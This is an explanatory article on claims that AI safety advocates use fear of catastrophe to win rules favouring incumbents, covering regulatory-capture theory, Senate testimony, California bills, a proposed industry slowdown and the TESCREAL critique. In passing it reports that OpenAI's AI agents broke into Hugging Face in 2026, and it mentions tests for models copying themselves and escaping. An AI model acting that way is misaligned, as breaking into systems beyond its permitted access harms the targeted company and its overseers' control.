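# Accusations that AI safety advocates exploit fear and crises for regulatory advantage

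## What the accusation claims and where it came from

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The most extreme harm they fear is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, critics who agree on little else have accused them of using fear of such harm to win rules that favour large AI companies, their own movement or both. Some of these critics come from industry, including the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and the investor David Sacks. Scholars of AI ethics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the warnings to a group of seven ideologies that they call TESCREAL. Others borrow Naomi Klein's phrase "shock doctrine" and say that advocates wait for crises, or stage them, to push through policies they had already prepared.

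The people who give the warnings differ in what they stand to gain. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have warned of extinction while their companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models. A licence requirement would bind those companies, but it might also keep out their rivals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are academics who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Hinton also worked at Google until May 2023, when he left to speak freely about the dangers.

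Safety advocates also include nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Fortune (2023) reported that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the latter. Much of the field's money and staff comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. The groups overlap (Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic), and campaigners can gain grants, attention and influence from public alarm. But most academics and campaigners would earn nothing from reduced competition among AI companies, so Altman's motives can't be used as evidence of Bengio's.

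### The events of spring 2023

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why a proposal can go nowhere for years and then pass in weeks. Officials notice problems, specialists work out policies, and the political mood shifts, all largely independently. When the three line up, often after a shock, a policy window opens briefly, and people who already have a solution hurry to attach it to the current problem. Kingdon regarded this as ordinary politics. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened such a window for AI.

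The first large attempt to use it was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Its other demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter, which has gathered 31,810 signatures, also objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune covered it.

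On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces the hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Critics who allege regulatory capture rely heavily on this answer.

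Other parts of the testimony fit the charge less well. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the threshold for licensing could depend on computing power or, preferably, on what a model can do, and that startups, researchers and open-source developers below it should have a different framework. He told another senator that the pressure "should be on us" and on Google. He also rejected the pause letter's approach, saying that audits and safety tests mattered more than a fixed delay. But when Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate, Altman saw benefits as well as danger because a small number of developers is easier to watch, which a suspicious listener could take as a defence of oligopoly.

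Speakers at the hearing raised the risk of regulatory capture themselves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, warned that an agency might burden developers so heavily that only large companies could comply. He still asked for a safety review before wide release, modelled on drug approval, which was close to what Altman wanted. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and preferred to let injured people sue. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the only other company witness, argued for rules on risky uses of AI and did not join Altman in asking for licences.

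Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed. The statement proposes no law, so it is weak evidence of a plan to obtain one. But it put company chiefs and university scientists on the same list, which made it easier for critics to treat them as one group.

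### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article.

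The argument starts from the state's power to compel. An industry with political influence could ask for a cash subsidy, but that would attract new firms, which would take a share of it. A barrier to entry keeps the gain for existing firms. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough power to seek barriers to entry. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

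Rules that look like public protection can also shield an industry from competition. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were higher where trucks threatened the railways less. They were also higher where the roads were better, which suggests that legislators wanted to protect the roads too.

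Politics also doesn't always favour the largest firms. Stigler noted that under the American oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received a quota worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Those quotas would be a precedent for an AI law that exempted startups. Later scholars have also found Stigler's thesis too sweeping. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in his article and cites the phrase "as a rule" as an example.

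Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how a regulation can draw support both from people who believe in it and from people who profit from it. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle had expected companies to welcome attacks on costly regulations, but he found that some feared losing the rules. He used Sunday closing laws to explain why. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds and give them a public justification, while bootleggers support them because closed bars send customers to illegal sellers. The two groups need not conspire or even speak to each other, and the Baptists are sincere. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

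The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI safety in the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. According to Andreessen (2023), the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company chiefs who would profit from rules that shut out startups and open-source competitors. He argued that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. He also described the fear of AI as a "moral panic" of the kind that greets every new technology (SiliconANGLE, 2023). On a podcast the next month, Andreessen said that big companies want a "government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023).

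Andreessen went beyond Yandle's theory when he called the fear of AI a panic. The theory explains how a law finds support, and it applies whether or not Sunday drinking does any harm, so the claim of panic needs a separate argument. The coalition was also looser than the analogy implies. Baptists and bootleggers want the same closing law, but in 2023 the best-known demand of the AI Baptists was a pause that Altman opposed.

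### How companies influence AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied what capture of American AI policy would look like. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts: current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and some were in Britain and the European Union. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most and what examples came to mind.

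| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing resources that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
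| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over the press, and through it over policymakers | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three mentioned the use of policy to affect competition, the form of capture that Andreessen described, and two of them doubted that it applied. One said that developers were not seeking regulatory barriers to competition because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. The other thought such barriers irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The agenda-setting that interviewees described was often directed against regulation, with companies telling policymakers that rules would mean losing the race with China, or that safety and innovation were at odds. One interviewee reported hearing from industry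 that the people who really build AI are not worried about it.

Seventeen interviews cannot measure influence, and the table of channels may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think that American policy was already captured. But the study is evidence against the assumption that captured AI policy must be strict, and later work with a different method supports the same conclusion. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of large global AI events for known patterns of corporate influence. One of the most common justifications they found was that regulation stifles innovation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* grants that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, even though it opposes central regulation.

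Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some talk about regulatory capture, particularly when people at a company make accusations that benefit it. Their examples include Andreessen, whose firm announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates opposed to "misguided regulatory policy". An investor in startups has a stake in avoiding rules that may benefit an established developer.

### Four claims in one accusation

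The accusation often conflates four claims: that the warnings are insincere, that the danger is exaggerated, that the proposed rules would favour incumbents, and that the advocates' methods are manipulative. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false.

The charge of insincerity is about what particular people believe. Private messages that contradict public statements would be good evidence for it, but most of the existing evidence is weaker. Marcus, who sat beside Altman at the hearing, told senators that he could physically see Altman was sincere about the fears, and Altman testified that he had no equity in OpenAI. In a February 2015 blog post, months before co-founding the company, Altman had also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. However, Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling senators the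 country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Someone who never believed the warnings might change course like that, but so might a believer under pressure from competitors and a new administration. Even if an executive repeated the warnings without believing them, the warnings could still be accurate, and the rules that followed could still be fair to small firms.

Whether the danger is exaggerated depends on what AI systems can do, how they behave without supervision and how well safeguards hold. The 2023 signatures show that the fear extends well beyond people who sell AI models, but hundreds of experts can be sincerely wrong. Knowing who profits from a warning is a good reason to examine it closely, but does not establish whether it is exaggerated.

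Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on its effects. The economist Sam Peltzman, as reported in the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), observes that rules which improve safety on balance can still burden small firms most. Drug approval, for example, is expensive, and large manufacturers can bear the expense more easily than small innovators. Such rules can arise without bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes legislators who respond to understandable public worry about AI, know that they lack expertise, and turn to the dominant companies for it. Evidence that a law favours incumbents would come from its text and the record of its passage: the size of company at which duties begin, the exemptions, the cost of compliance, and who lobbied on which side. Even a proven advantage for large firms would not by itself amount to capture as Wei and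 colleagues define it, because their definition requires that industry influence produce an outcome against the public interest. A licensing rule that hurt startups but prevented a catastrophe would not meet that definition.

The charge of manipulation concerns advocates' conduct, such as concealing funding, using misleading statistics, staging an incident, or pressuring people who are too frightened to weigh what they hear. Whether advocates do these things is a separate question from whether their warning is true or their proposed law is good. Testing the charge means checking who funded a campaign and whether they disclosed it, whether its factual claims are accurate, and whether the proposed remedy is relevant to the crisis that campaigners cite. The fact that a proposal was ready before the crisis is weak evidence of manipulation, since on Kingdon's account most proposals that pass through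 a policy window were prepared beforehand.

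## The charge of regulatory capture from industry, and the answers

Critics in industry mainly argue that AI safety rules would protect the largest developers from competition, and many infer that the warnings behind the rules are insincere. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain and once taught Sam Altman, made both claims in an October 2023 interview with The Australian Financial Review. He said some large technology companies did not want to compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

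"Open source" here mostly means open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Ng said lobbyists used the fear of extinction to argue for laws that would badly damage the people who build and share such models. He was particularly worried that licensing could crush innovation. Developers cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious regulator might refuse to license any open release. But Ng did not reject all regulation. Business Insider also reported his view that lawmakers should design any necessary rules thoughtfully.

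Yann LeCun took Ng's side the same week, in posts addressed to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other worried academics. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he accused company leaders, including Altman and Demis Hassabis, of massive lobbying to regulate the industry in their own favour. He was gentler with the academics. Hinton and Bengio, Baptists in Yandle's terms, were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to ban open research and open models, LeCun wrote. He called the doomsday scenarios preposterous, and thought it far more dangerous for a few American and Chinese companies to control AI. He accepted regulation of AI products but not of research and development.

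Both men had interests of their own. Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models and, The Decoder suggested, may have hoped to make them a standard platform, as Google had done with Android on phones. The Decoder also noted that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open strategy himself. If so, Meta's interest is weak evidence about whether he meant what he said. The interests of the executives he accused are likewise weak evidence about their sincerity.

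### Sacks against Anthropic

By October 2025 the main accuser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as President Trump's adviser on AI, and the accusation had narrowed to one company, Anthropic. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

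The case became more detailed in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory testing of frontier models. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argued that only rich companies could afford independent tests and that a ten-person startup could not staff a complex compliance programme. He compared the plan to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generic ones. He also argued that if open models disappeared, business customers would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic.

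In August Sacks repeated the charge on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. He then wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China, without such constraints, moved ahead (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks invests in startups, and in office he had argued against state regulation of AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that he also led attempts to stop Trump's 2026 order on government testing of frontier models. That testing was voluntary, so his opposition is not limited to rules that a small company could not afford.

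### What a fixed cost does to small companies

The core economic argument behind the charge is sound. Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to buy an annual audit costing $5 million.

| Annual revenue | Audit as share of revenue | Share if the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% | 0% |
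| $20 million | 25% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the audit costs the smallest company 2,500 times as much as the largest, relative to revenue. The smallest company may close or sell itself to a competitor that already has an audit department. The largest company might gladly pay $5 million a year for that result. With the exemption, the startup pays nothing. A company just above the line still pays 1 percent of its revenue, which gives it some reason to stay below. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *AI #132 Part 2* that critics keep saying size thresholds favour large companies when such rules apply only to large companies.

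Mowshowitz is right about the direct cost. Open-weight models are a harder case because many startups adapt a model published by a much larger company. A $500 million exemption would not cover Meta. If an audit rule or the threat of liability led Meta to stop publishing its models, exempt startups would lose the models they build on, even though they faced no direct cost. Some duties are also harder for open-weight developers of any size to meet. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor it for misuse, fix faults or withdraw it, but a developer that has published the weights cannot do this for other people's copies.

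How a rule measures a company's size also matters. A young company might have $20 million in revenue and $1 billion from investors, and spend most of the money on one very large training run. A revenue threshold would exempt this company, but a threshold based on computing power could cover it, and the audit would again cost a quarter of its revenue.

In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), conservative columnist Erick Erickson asks why Amodei, in his September 2026 essay on slowing AI, calls for audits but doesn't mention product liability. An audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. Erickson says Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column. The question is still a good one, but safety advocates can answer that damages paid after a catastrophe come too late.

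Kahn answers the cost argument by saying that a burden on small firms need not end competition. Restaurant chains probably find it easier than family businesses to comply with food safety and labour law, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison suggests that fixed costs can be tolerable. It is weaker for frontier AI, where computing power is already too expensive for nearly everyone and another barrier could matter to the few companies that remain.

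### Replies about motive

Hinton replied to Ng within days that one fact did not fit the theory that extinction risk was a big-tech conspiracy: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Hassabis, who still worked at Google, told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that people should start discussing rules for superintelligent AI well before it exists. Hinton's reply is stronger than Hassabis's because Hinton had given up a job in the industry that the warnings supposedly served.

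The blogger Scott Alexander gave the fullest answer to the charge of regulatory capture in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the company leaders held these fears before they had companies, and that the warnings would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot.

For the first, he cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. By his account, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey belongs to a series that began in 2016. In the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent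 chance to an outcome that bad, depending on how the question was worded, so "over half" would be only a little higher than before. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

These figures show that concern is common among academics, but without separate results for each group, they do not show that academics are "just as concerned" as company staff. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is even harder to reconcile with a corporate plot.

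Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was discussing AI risk before he had a company to protect. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a discussion of AI risk whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI organisations and hoped to get them to cooperate on safety. His 2026 proposal for companies to slow down together is consistent with what he said then.

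The third argument gets some support from one of Anthropic's critics, the investor Gavin Baker, who complained on *All-In* that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. If he is right, using the warnings to win an advantage over startups would also do Anthropic considerable harm. Anthropic could still gain overall if the eventual rule were valuable enough, so this argument is weaker than the historical one.

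Amodei's long-held belief is good evidence against the charge that he invented his fears to sell a policy, but it does not establish what the policy would do or whether the fears are correct. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf makes the latter point in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He accepts that AI insiders mean what they say, but argues that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them."

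### The California bills and the testing proposal

Anthropic's replies about the effect of regulation rely on exemptions. Its co-founder Jack Clark replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels, and said that acting early could prevent the kind of harsh reaction that the nuclear industry had met.

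In a thread on X in August 2026, Amodei said it was a "false choice" to pick between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, including makers of open-weight models. He argued that AI concentrates power whatever the law does, because it favors whoever has the most computing power, and that open weights only partly correct this. He cited two California bills as examples of laws that exempt small companies.

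SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write safety plans, to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, and it allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, a position that Amodei now describes as ambivalent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

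This record is hard to reconcile with Ng's claim that large companies use extinction fears to get restrictive laws. When a legislature passed such a law, three of the largest developers fought it. They may have wanted a different law, such as the federal licence Altman described in 2023, but they did not act as if strict rules in general would benefit them.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Amodei's summary of the law is slightly too generous. Companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from the heavier duties, but any developer that trains a model above the law's computing threshold, which few startups do, must still publish a short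 report on it and notify the state of serious incidents.

Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that the law would formalise what it and other frontier developers already did, so supporting the bill committed it to little that was new. The companies most likely to face new costs were its largest rivals. That is a commercial advantage of a kind, but different from the one Sacks alleged. His complaint about startups makes more sense as an objection to fifty states writing different laws. Clark answered that Anthropic would prefer one federal standard and had backed the state bill because Congress had not acted.

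Amodei's June 2026 testing proposal goes much further, and the capture charge is stronger against it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could be a public agency, as in aviation, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and would let the government block models only over the four dangers.

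A computing threshold would spare most startups. But Amodei also writes that regulators should be able to reverse a release, which is possible for a model on Anthropic's servers but not for one that people have downloaded. An open-weight developer would have to satisfy the testers the first time, while a closed competitor could release a model, fix it and release it again. His call for developers to protect their model weights from theft would also need an exception for those who intend to give the weights away. The unequal treatment may be justified if open weights do make dangerous abilities impossible to withdraw, but it would still favour companies that sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic.

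### Slowing down together

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes something that looks more like a cartel than a regulation. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, a step Anthropic promised to take on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

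Sacks replied: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." This implies that a company worried about its own speed can slow down by itself. Companies can pause alone. Kahn reported that OpenAI halted parts of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Sacks also said that METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named as a possible inspector, was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An inspector assigned by a public body would be more convincing than one a company picks for itself.

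An AI company that stops development on its own falls behind rivals that continue, and their models may be just as dangerous. If the companies agree to stop together, none of them falls behind. But the agreement also removes the pressure to give customers a better product. Antitrust law exists to protect that pressure, so the same agreement can be both a safety measure and a restraint of trade. Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society justify a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety.

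Four consumers filed a class action on this theory on 18 September 2026. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and OpenAI's public response as the acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a colleague then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their theory does not require them to be.

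Officials were suspicious of the waiver too. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the exemption sought as broad, whereas Amodei had called his narrow. Critics of monopoly agreed with the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But some senators tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed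 to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Whether a joint slowdown would entrench the leaders depends on whom it binds. Amodei says Anthropic's preferred version would restrain only the very best models and let others catch up, so Anthropic would lose its lead. Limits that also applied to challengers as they reached the frontier could keep the current leaders ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the slowdown, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

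On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Sacks had said companies could do this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published with the announcement, proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic accepted a real commercial cost, which counts against the charge of insincerity. But the delay does not bind its competitors, so Amodei still has a reason to want them to slow down, and a court would still have to decide whether they may agree to do so.

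## The charge from AI ethics scholars, and the answers

Scholars who study how AI systems discriminate, exploit workers or spread falsehoods also accuse safety advocates of fearmongering, but unlike Ng and LeCun they want more regulation of AI companies. They say that talk of extinction diverts attention from people whom AI already harms, and that it gives the companies authority by making the people who build the technology the experts on its dangers. *Nature*'s editors made the complaint about diverted attention when they urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

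The charge does not depend on anyone lying. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) quotes one critic's explanation that rich people might sincerely worry most about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

### The reply to the pause letter

In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". The Future of Life Institute cited it in the 2023 pause letter, and the four responded within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including one they had proposed themselves, for watermarking systems that help people tell real media from synthetic. But they thought "fearmongering and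 AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these recommendations.

They also disagreed with the letter about who is responsible for the harms. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes them to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Regulators can fine a corporation, unlike a hypothetical machine that has escaped control, so the four wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

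Mitchell came closer to alleging that someone stood to gain, saying the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, three months later, which would be consistent with wanting to slow competitors down. But that is little evidence of why thousands of other people signed. Mitchell had an interest too, since she worked for Hugging Face, a company whose business depends on people sharing AI models.

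### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres make the complaint as part of a much larger argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in *First Monday* in April 2024. They mainly criticise the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that could do any intellectual task a person can, and regulatory advantage is a smaller part of their argument. They asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists their evidence: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and related movements.

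The acronym stands for seven ideologies. Gebru and Torres coined it because they kept having to list several of them after the same person's name, as they explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

| Ideology | Central idea | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become a superior "posthuman" species | Nick Bostrom, philosopher |
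| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More, founder of the Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people and transform history | Ray Kurzweil, inventor |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and machine minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel, AI researcher |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many who do so conclude that AI matters most | Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the website LessWrong |
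| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, philosopher |
| Longtermism | The far future may hold so many people that its interests outweigh most present concerns | Hilary Greaves, philosopher |

Gebru and Torres trace all seven to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and his followers encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to stop others from having any. California forcibly sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 to 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later (Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* sets out the chronology). A second wave began around 1990, based on the hope that genetic engineering and other technologies could improve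 a person within one generation. The Extropians were its first organised transhumanist group. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part, and Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, wanted to build a "transhuman AGI".

Gebru and Torres also say that the early eugenicists' racism, class prejudice and preoccupation with IQ persist in these communities. They cite 1996 messages on the Extropians' mailing list that ranked races by intelligence, and approving references to the work of Charles Murray, whom they consider a scientific racist. A former effective altruist described an internal scoring system that took points away from candidates with an IQ of 100.

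Gebru and Torres then argue that hopes of an AGI paradise and fears of an AGI apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", since both make AGI the most important project in history. Bostrom, for example, wrote that "doom" was the default outcome of an AGI with the wrong goals, but still wanted people to build one with the right goals. They argue that the fear also protects the builders, who can call themselves safety organisations "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". Meanwhile, Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter."

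Gebru and Torres propose building only systems with defined tasks, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, but for a system meant to do everything, "one cannot design appropriate tests". In 2022 Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had generated authoritative-sounding nonsense with it.

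Outsiders can still test a general model for particular dangers, as Amodei's 2026 proposal would require. But a model could pass all those tests and still be unfit to advise a patient or a court, so the objection has some merit. The remedy, however, goes much further than a licence. It would end frontier AI as companies now build it and hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most, so it clearly would not benefit incumbents.

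Gebru and Torres criticize both people who welcome AGI and people who fear it. They list Marc Andreessen, who accused safety advocates of being bootleggers, as an influential supporter alongside Altman and Musk. But an advocate who wants nobody to build AGI already agrees with their main demand.

### The argument over the acronym

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts that the label describes something real. Brennan compares it to "liberal democracy", a concept a medieval peasant would need to understand before an argument between Republicans and Democrats made sense. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligence should spread to the stars. However, Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held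 them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting a posthuman future.

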